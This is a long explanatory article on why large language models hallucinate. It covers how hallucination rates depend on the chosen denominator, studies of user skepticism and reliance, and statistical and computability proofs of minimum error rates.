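# Hallucination in large language models: why it is hard to eliminate, and what experiments with controlled error rates show about users

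## What hallucination means and how its rate is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts, summarise documents and write code, and some of their output is wrong. Researchers call a wrong statement a hallucination when it is plausible and carries no sign of doubt. They borrowed the word from psychology and pathology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call the resemblance loose.

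In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund whose initials do not match, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, as PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

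Pretraining is the first stage of building such a model. The developer runs a huge body of text through it and adjusts its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to whatever word actually follows. The text carries no labels for true and false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns only what text tends to look like. Spelling follows regular patterns, and models pick it up. The meaning of a rare acronym follows no pattern: either the text contained it often enough to leave a trace, or it did not. In the second case the model still assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and some businesslike string of words comes out on top. (Statistical proofs turn this intuition into a minimum error rate for pretrained models.)

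A pretrained model completes text and does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. These stages reduce hallucination but do not eliminate it, and *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on new facts can encourage it to hallucinate. A chatbot that has learned to answer every question will give an expansion of PGGB even if it did not learn one in pretraining.

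The alternative is abstention, a response that gives no answer. "I don't know" is an abstention, and so is asking the user where the letters PGGB appeared. Abstaining prevents a false statement but adds no knowledge, and a model that always abstained would be useless. A model needs a usable measure of its own uncertainty to abstain at the right moments.

The standard term for a trustworthy measure of that kind is "calibrated", which means that the probabilities a model assigns match how often things turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Calibration differs from accuracy. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly but is perfectly calibrated, because it assigns 0% confidence to each answer.

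### False, unfaithful, or just mistaken

Researchers define hallucination differently, which affects what their tests count. Huang and colleagues distinguish two types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied. In their example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountains. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same division.

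Bang and colleagues argue that the first category should not count as hallucination. They judge an answer by whether it is consistent with what the model had access to, meaning its training data and the text in front of it. They imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. The answer is out of date and false, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. If a model is instead given a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination under their definition because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place there.

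Their main argument is that the two errors need different remedies. Newer information corrects an out-of-date answer, while abstention prevents an invented one, and a single score for both gives a developer little guidance on which to work on. The distinction is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by building questions from Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data of most advanced models, and by asking about things that do not exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a benchmark measures whatever its definition of hallucination encodes, so the choice of definition affects the results. The narrower definition seems less useful for studying users, because someone who books a trip on an out-of-date answer is as badly off as someone who books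 on an invented one. A definition broad enough for both purposes is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or unsupported by its source.

That definition would also include some errors that have little to do with missing knowledge. For example, chatbots have been notorious for miscounting the letters in a word. Kalai and colleagues explain that this happens because models process text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and a token does not show its letters. They still call these errors hallucinations, but it is better to distinguish them from errors caused by missing knowledge. The word is in the user's question, so no fact is missing. A better representation of the text would fix the miscounting, but it would not give a model the birthday of a person its training data never mentioned.

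### One set of answers, three rates

Even with an agreed definition, "the hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning until someone says what the errors are a share of. A pair of OpenAI models from 2025 shows how much this matters. SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single right answer. In OpenAI's published figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The same numbers yield three different rates:

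| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26/100; 75/100 | 26% | 75% |
| answers given | 26/48; 75/99 | 54% | 76% |
| responses that were not correct | 26/78; 75/76 | 33% | 99% |

The first row shows what OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) labels "hallucination rate". By that measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini makes about a third as many errors as o4-mini. The second row shows how often each model is wrong when it gives an answer. The gap is smaller here, at 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% for o4-mini, and even the newer model's answers are wrong more often than right. A user who has received an answer needs this second figure, since the abstentions don't help them judge that answer.

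The third row follows the definition in Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis. A grading model sorts each response into one of four classes: correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). An answer of 25 where the question asked for one decimal place and the truth is 24.8 counts as partially correct. The hallucination rate is then

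i / (p + i + a)

so correct answers drop out entirely. (The SimpleQA figures have no partial class, so p is zero there.) The formula asks how often a model bluffs when it does not have the right answer, which is a reasonable thing to want to know. It can mislead anyone who takes it for the chance of being told something false. A model that gets 99 questions right out of 100 and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets ten right and ten wrong and abstains on the other eighty has a rate of 11%, although half of what it asserts is false.

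In the results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku comes close to the second case. It had one of the lower hallucination rates, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it got right. The test therefore also reports an index, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and treats an abstention as zero. On the SimpleQA figures above, that index would be −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the model with the lowest hallucination rate is still not the one with the highest accuracy.

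Measured error rates also depend on the instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident, whereas SimpleQA usually poses only the question. Repeat runs also differ somewhat. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on the OpenAI pair, the newer model (which they call GPT-5-mini) was wrong on 20.8% of all questions and o4-mini on 76.8%. The newer model's rate shifted by about five points from the earlier figure, much less than the 28-point change from counting errors as a share of answers given instead of all questions.

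### Counting errors in long answers

Most real answers are longer than a name or a date. A biography may contain thirty statements, two of them false, and marking the whole response right or wrong loses most of that information, so testers check each factual claim separately. For two public sets of prompts, OpenAI had its o3 model list every relevant claim in a response. Other copies of o3 with web access then marked the claims, in batches of ten, as true, false or unsure. On a related test, using prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, the automatic grader agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Still, disagreement on 25% of claims is large compared with the hallucination rates this method produces.

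OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows those rates. For o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The per-claim and per-response rates measure different things, and neither can be calculated from the other. o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per response and so must have averaged roughly one wrong one, yet more than three quarters of its responses had no major error. This is possible because the claim count includes minor errors, and errors may also cluster in a few responses.

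OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking show that one model's hallucination rate can vary widely with the test and with web access, so a percentage means little without those details. Without web access, the model was wrong on 40% of SimpleQA questions. When it wrote biographies of notable people, also without web access, 3.7% of its claims were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With web access, that fell to 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The SimpleQA and biography rates are consistent because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, while a biography mixes hard facts with easy ones.

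Developers still publish hallucination percentages without saying what they are percentages of. For example, the launch page for OpenAI's September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for its predecessor. Using archived copies of the page, Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the 4.2% became 2% within hours and later went back to 4.2%. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and to ordinary noise between test runs. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the accompanying technical document omits even the number of test items. Without knowing that number and what the percentages are shares of, outsiders can't tell whether a move from 4.2% to 2% is large.

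### Doubting, checking and relying

A false answer does harm when somebody acts on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three things that studies of users often conflate. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which a person can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is letting the response affect one's decision. Reliance is usually desirable when the answer is correct; the problem is over-reliance, which means relying on a wrong answer.

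Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they can claim a discount after they have flown. One customer is skeptical but in a hurry, and buys the ticket without verifying the answer. Another does try to verify it, but reads the wrong paragraph of the airline's policy page, sees nothing amiss and buys. Both have relied on the error. A third finds the correct rule and does not buy. A fourth, who never trusts chatbots, ignores the answer without checking it and does not buy either. A study that recorded only purchases would put the first two customers in one group and the last two in another, and would not show who doubted the answer or who checked it.

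Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies and list reliance as a focus of all 18, verification as a focus of six, and skepticism as a focus of two. When a warning label changes people's decisions, researchers often infer that it made people more skeptical, without measuring skepticism.

How people respond to hallucinations matters more because developers are not about to eliminate them. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, but also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because no model could determine the answers to some questions. How often a model guesses is therefore a choice, and the models people use today do guess. People's responses would still matter if models made fewer errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite medical evidence in which members of the public working with a model did worse than the same model did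 alone.

Good models often make too few errors for experiments on how users respond to them. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and each participant asks ten questions, fewer than one participant in five will see a natural error, meaning one that the unaltered model makes by itself. Many experimenters therefore plant errors, and some fix their frequency in advance (a set error rate). A set rate can be compared with a published error rate only if both use the same denominator. If participants receive an answer to every question, the set rate is a share of answers given, so the comparable SimpleQA figure is 54%, not the 26% that OpenAI published, which is a share of all questions.

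## Statistical proofs that pretrained models make errors

A pretrained model must invent answers, like the false expansions of PGGB, at a rate that depends on how many facts its training data mentions only once. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model hallucinates certain facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear only once, even if every statement in its training data is true.

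Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another example, the publication year of *The Shining* (1977), which a model can learn only by seeing it often enough. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong. For example, a model that has learned how numbers work can infer that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair before.

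### Estimating what the training data left out

Suppose the training data consists of ten statements drawn at random from everything people write about birthdays. Four give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different person's. A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone not in the sample. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once, which here is 3/10, or 30%.

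We can see why this works by hiding one statement at a time and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do when the hidden statement is about Einstein or Curie, but not when it is about one of the three people who appear once. So a statement is new relative to the other nine in three cases out of ten. The estimate is rough with so small a sample, but with 100 million statements, the guarantee in the supplementary proofs of Kalai and colleagues puts it within 0.06 percentage points of the true value, with 99% probability.

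The singleton rate is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. In the sample, three of the five people appear once. They make up 60% of the people but only 30% of the statements, so the singleton rate is 30%.

Now take a calibrated model trained on those statements. If about 30% of what people write about birthdays concerns people missing from the sample, then the model has to give about 30% of its probability to statements it has not seen. Nothing in its training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of that 30% therefore goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the theorem, with at least 99% probability,

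hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large, which leaves the singleton rate and miscalibration.

Kalai and Vempala also show that, in general, calibration alone does not force a hallucination rate much above this lower bound. They construct a model that would be useless as a chatbot. It memorises its training facts, usually repeats one of them, and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. This model is very nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

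They do not measure the singleton rate, the share of items that appear exactly once, in any real training set. They suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches appear once, in which case a calibrated model would get about half of its statements about lunches wrong. A bigger training set may not help. In many collections that follow a power law, where a few items are very common and most are rare, the singleton rate stays constant as the collection grows.

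### Generating is at least as hard as judging

The 2024 theorem left out prompts and abstentions. Kalai and Vempala added both in their *Nature* paper with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, which also explains more kinds of error. They show that any language model can be used as a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. If the model is bad at telling valid texts from errors, it must generate errors.

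They start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The number of texts in each is |V| and |E|. The training text contains no errors. Imagine an exam in which each question shows the model one text. Half the time the examiner draws a valid text, choosing common ones more often, just as they occur in training text. The other half of the time the examiner picks an error, with every error equally likely. The model passes a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, which is what each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The misclassification rate is the share of exam questions that this rule gets wrong. Theorem 1 is then

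error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration on the texts to which the model gives a probability of more than 1/|E| each. It is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives these texts and their share of the training text.

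The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. If the model assigns an error a probability above 1/|E|, that error adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate, because it appears in the exam with probability only 1/(2|E|).

The rule misclassifies valid texts that fall below the threshold. Valid texts make up half the exam, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives b, the share of training text below the threshold. The model puts at least b − δ of its probability there, by the definition of δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors. Adding the probability of errors above the threshold gives the theorem.

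The theorem's lower bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose the training data never gave a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the exam, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

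Some models make no errors, and the theorem has to allow for them. For example, a model could recite the birthdays it has memorised and answer "I don't know" to every other question. Suppose that 20% of birthday statements concern people missing from its training data, and that ordinary text always gives the date. All the model's responses lie above the threshold, but those responses make up only 80% of ordinary text. So δ is 20%, which is enough to lower the error floor to zero. The theorem rules out a model that has both few errors and a small δ when it cannot tell valid texts from errors.

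### Why pretraining makes δ small

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The developer trains the model to minimise its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(x) over training texts x, where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. If the model gives 90% of its probability to texts above the threshold, but they make up only 80% of training text, multiplying the probabilities of those texts by a factor slightly below one and then rescaling all probabilities to total 100% lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues calculate that the slope of the loss with respect to that factor has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a simple rescaling would therefore lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

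This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that has learned nothing about language and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. The weakness helps the argument because a pretrained model needs to meet only this condition for the floor to apply.

The evidence that large models meet it is indirect. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper reprints a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. Afterwards they matched less well. Kalai and Vempala point out that picking among four options is not the same as generating free text, which is what their theorem is about. The calculation gives a good reason to expect a small δ in a pretrained model, and no reason to expect one in a finished chatbot. (Whether a finished chatbot can escape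 the result by abstaining is a separate dispute.)

### A floor for birthdays

Theorem 2 extends the result to prompts, such as a question about a named person's birthday. It has the same form, except that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. The error rate is a share of all responses, including abstentions. Each prompt counts in proportion to how often it appears in the training text.

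Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from the possible answers with equal probability and independently of every other question. The training text either gives the correct answer or abstains. If a question never appears with its answer, then that answer had no influence on training. One can therefore pretend that chance picks it only after training has finished. Whatever the classifier does on such questions, it will be wrong half the time on average. Doubling that half gives the full share of unseen facts, which the singleton rate estimates. With at least 99% probability,

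error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention.

For birthdays, suppose the singleton rate is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates, and N is 100 million. The term for wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the sample-size term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46 points. If δ is zero, the floor is 20 − 0.55 − 1.46, or about 18.0%. The other half of Theorem 3 describes a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most 20.1% here, so the floor could not be raised much.

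The sample-size term matters more when there are fewer examples:

| Birthday examples in training (N) | Sample-size term | Floor with a 20% singleton rate and δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 18.9% |

N counts only examples of the kind of fact in question. Training data may contain trillions of words and still include too few statements about, say, the founding dates of village choirs for the theorem to give a lower bound on the model's errors. The model may still get those dates wrong, even though this theorem can't prove that it will.

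Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to fix the problem, as the calibrated model in Theorem 3 shows. When the training text does not include the answer to a question, the model abstains exactly as often as the writers of that text do for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. Whether writers abstain depends on what they know, which differs from what the model has learned. Someone who writes an obituary, for example, knows the birthday and states it.

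### How far the assumptions hold

Real training text contains mistakes, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise error rates above their lower bound. That seems right for popular misconceptions, but they offer no formal proof.

They also assume that each fact has only one wording. They can fix the date format for a birthday, but ordinary text states the same fact in many ways and many languages, and they expect more hallucination in that case. Counting singletons in a real training set would also be difficult, because it requires recognising the same birthday in an obituary, a table and a translated biography. The 20% in the example is illustrative and was not measured.

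Some departures from the proof's idealized assumptions could instead lower the minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, and they accept that a model might hallucinate less when documents contain several. One fact can also imply another. If Wilkins ate at the restaurant on Tuesday, she has eaten there at some point. And many supposedly arbitrary facts follow a pattern. If lots of people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and guess well about days it had never read about.

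The error rate also depends on the mix of questions. Theorem 3 weights questions by how often they come up in training text, while users ask whatever they like. Kalai and Vempala note that a prompt may already contain the fact, so the model doesn't have to invent it. Other prompts, such as their example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", may have no true completion. The 18% figure is therefore the minimum error rate for a calibrated model that answers questions in the proportions found in its training text, not a forecast of how often a chatbot will get birthdays wrong.

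### Invented references and miscounted letters

Chatbots are notorious for citing articles that do not exist, and the singleton rate does not explain this well. Researchers want others to find their work, so even an obscure article tends to appear on its author's website and CV and in several indexes. References should therefore have a low singleton rate, and the lower bound in Theorem 3 should be close to zero. Invented references do not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but they do mean that rare facts cannot be the only cause of hallucination.

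Kalai and colleagues suggest that errors in references could come from a poor model. A plain database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable than a neural network. Kalai and Vempala had earlier pointed to limited capacity, because a model has to store a huge number of other facts alongside the references.

Theorem 2 formalizes this explanation. Each setting of a model's parameters can be used as a classifier with the best threshold, and opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any setting achieves. In the theorem, 2 × opt can then replace 2 × the misclassification rate. If no setting can separate valid responses from errors, every version of the model will make errors, however much data it trains on.

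One example is the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Given the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability after both. If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

Letter counting fits the same account. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, but the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted reliably. If the two models had similar training data, the improvement came from a better model rather than additional facts.

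The "poor model" account is harder to use for predictions than the singleton rate, which can in principle predict an error rate before anyone trains the model. For a trigram model, opt is easy to work out, but nobody can search every setting of a large modern model to find opt for references. Calling a model poor is therefore closer to a diagnosis made after the errors have appeared.

### Experiments with the singleton rate

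Testing the theory requires training data in which the experimenter knows every fact and how often it appears. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built such data and varied the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. It then generated 10,000 records, and any record missing from the full set of true records counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate increased from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

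The hallucination rate rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts. It rose only half as steeply as the singleton rate alone would suggest, but miscalibration also grew, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns use the inequality as a guide rather than strictly checking it, and they found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the kind of model and data.

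They then fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The four were two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again hallucinated less.

In a more surprising experiment, they made calibration worse on purpose. With the singleton rate held at about 28%, they trained the smaller T5 model normally for most of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as when a named person was born, stayed about where it had been before the change. Without the repeats, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination remained higher, so the method reduced hallucination but gave up further gains in accuracy.

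Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generates them more often and produces fewer statements that it cannot classify as true or false. They warn that such a model may keep producing whatever its developers chose to repeat.

The effect varied. In both GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages made little difference in any of the four models. The theorem allows for this, because miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate without requiring the actual rate to fall. The results also show that less calibration does not always mean fewer errors.

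Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as largely corroborating the relationship. The experiments support it for small models and tidy, artificial facts, but models the size of GPT-2 are much smaller than those people now use. The support is also not entirely independent, because Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal.

### Bounds that do not need calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, giving up calibration to avoid hallucination works only if the model also stops saying anything new. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Every training statement is true by assumption, so every hallucination is an innovation. They also prove that almost everything new the model says is false.

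The result assumes that facts are few compared with plausible statements, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Suppose there are at most a million facts, and a trillion plausible statements that are not in the training data. Then, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the new statements a model generates are hallucinations. A model that says something new 20% of the time would be wrong in practically all of those cases, whether or not it is calibrated.

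This result is very tight as a statement about the innovation rate. It becomes much looser when Das and Srivastava convert it into a statement about the share of facts missing from the training data, the measure Kalai and Vempala used in their 2024 theorem. With a million facts and 20% missing, Das and Srivastava's floor is about 0.00002%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Kalai and Vempala get a floor of nearly 20% from the same numbers, but only by assuming that all unseen statements are, on average, equally common. Without that assumption, their floor shrinks as the training set grows and, in this example, disappears at about 2,000 documents. Das and Srivastava's floor does not shrink with more data.

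A model could avoid errors by repeating only what it has read, but its output would be narrower. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies this tradeoff in a different framework, where breadth means the fraction of a language's valid sentences that an algorithm eventually produces. For any hallucination rate above zero, it constructs a collection of languages for which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, however narrow its output.

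Das and Srivastava tested their idea on models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews and counted how many generated texts were new. A human judge and four language models then decided whether each text could pass as a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new. In another test, on artificial biographies like those of Miao and Kearns, every new record was false.

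These are easy cases for the theory. Deciding whether a text could pass as a review differs from checking whether it is true, and such simple models have little ability to work out anything new and correct. The framework does not account for that ability either, because it counts as facts only what the source of the training data might contain. Kalai and Vempala give the example of 17 < 124,398. If nobody has ever written that inequality down, a model that produces it has produced something new and correct.

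## Computability proofs and the dispute over "unavoidable"

The statistical proofs concern facts that a model can only memorise. Computability proofs cover questions that follow strict rules, such as problems in arithmetic and logic, and show that no program can answer all of them correctly. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used such a proof to conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models.

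The proofs are set in a simplified world where every question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). The function f is computable, meaning that some program always finishes and outputs f(s) for any s. A language model is also a program that always finishes. In training, it receives pairs of questions and correct answers, and it can change after every pair. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f(s) on at least one question.

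This definition covers much more than plausible, confidently stated falsehoods. Any output other than f(s) counts as a hallucination, including a correct answer in different words. "I don't know" also counts, unless that is f(s).

### The diagonal argument

The proof adapts an argument that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose every answer is a whole number and the models are in a numbered list, with each stage of a model's training counted as a separate model. The table shows the first four models and the first four questions.

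| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **1** | 9 | 7 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | **8** | 7 |
| Model 4 | 5 | 2 | 9 | **6** |
| Truth | 5 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The bottom row adds one to each number on the diagonal. Model 1 is therefore wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, however long the list is. If a program can generate the list, a program can also compute the correct answers. For question 1,000, it runs model 1,000 on the question and adds one. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in this group.

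In the table, each model gets three questions out of four right. A second theorem gives each model infinitely many errors. The correct answer to question 1,000 now has to differ from the answers of all the first 1,000 models, for example by being one more than the largest of those answers. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, and model 1,000 is wrong from question 1,000 onwards.

No program can list all the programs that always finish, so a third theorem applies to one model at a time. For every computable model, there is a computable truth that it gets wrong infinitely often. That truth has to vary from model to model, because a program that computes any given truth is itself a model that always gets it right.

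### What the argument leaves open

The diagonal argument fixes the models first and then constructs correct answers that contradict theirs. In the real world, though, the answers to most questions exist before anyone builds a model. Xu and colleagues reason that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. That step is weak, because the theorems show that each model would err in some possible world, which could be very different from ours.

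Their list of problems that are too hard for fast models is more convincing, because the correct answers are fixed in advance. One problem is to list every string of n letters that can be made from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than a quadrillion such strings, and no polynomial-time model can produce the complete list for every n, though few users ask a chatbot for a list that long. Another is to decide whether some of the integers in a given set add up to a given total. A polynomial-time model that always answers must get some of these wrong, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

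The theorems also give no error rate. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. Under the second theorem, model 11 is wrong on every question from the eleventh onwards, but those make up only about 0.1% of what users ask. If users mostly asked later questions, the same model could be wrong nearly all the time.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raised a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*. He thought the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to explain why a model makes a particular error. He also pointed out that models hallucinate on simple requests, which a proof about very hard problems does not explain.

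### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs. But they prove that the probability of a model receiving one of those inputs can be made arbitrarily close to zero, regardless of what the correct answers are or what mix of questions people ask.

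Their proof uses a deliberately crude program that stores each training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when the same question comes up, and otherwise returns a blank. Very long questions are rare, so the designer can set a length limit that people's questions will rarely exceed. Only finitely many questions fit within that limit, and a large enough training set will contain nearly all of those that people are at all likely to ask.

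The proof requires every training answer to be acceptable and the training questions to come from the same distribution as users' questions. It also requires an unrealistic amount of data. For example, "What does PGGB stand for?" is 25 characters long. An alphabet of only 27 characters gives about 6 × 10³⁵ strings of that length, and a memoriser designed to cover them would need even more training examples. The result is compatible with the singleton bound because a training set of this size would leave very few likely questions unseen.

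A better training method would not help much without further assumptions. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that for any training method and any fixed number of examples, there is some set of correct answers and some mix of questions for which the model is wrong at least half of the time on average. They do not conclude that real models need so much data, because real language has patterns that a model can use. They left those patterns out so that their result would need only assumptions as weak as those behind the diagonal argument.

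They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the training data or the algorithm rather than the limit shown by the diagonal argument. That seems right, and it is a good rebuttal of the claim that computability theory explains chatbots' errors, but it gives little reason to expect those errors to become negligible soon.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) challenges the requirement that training data resemble future questions. Because the world changes, no finite record of the past can guarantee correct answers about an unlimited future. The model that named Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics made this kind of error. Like the diagonal argument, this objection does not establish how often a model will be wrong. A model could also decline to answer questions about events after its training data ends.

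### Abstaining on questions that have answers

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, allows a system to abstain on a yes-or-no question from the start, and counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any system that must answer "yes" or "no" to all such questions will therefore get some wrong. The correct answers are fixed in advance and no program can give all of them, so this argument avoids the main weakness of the diagonal proof. A system that may abstain can avoid all errors by never answering, but that leaves open how much it can answer without error.

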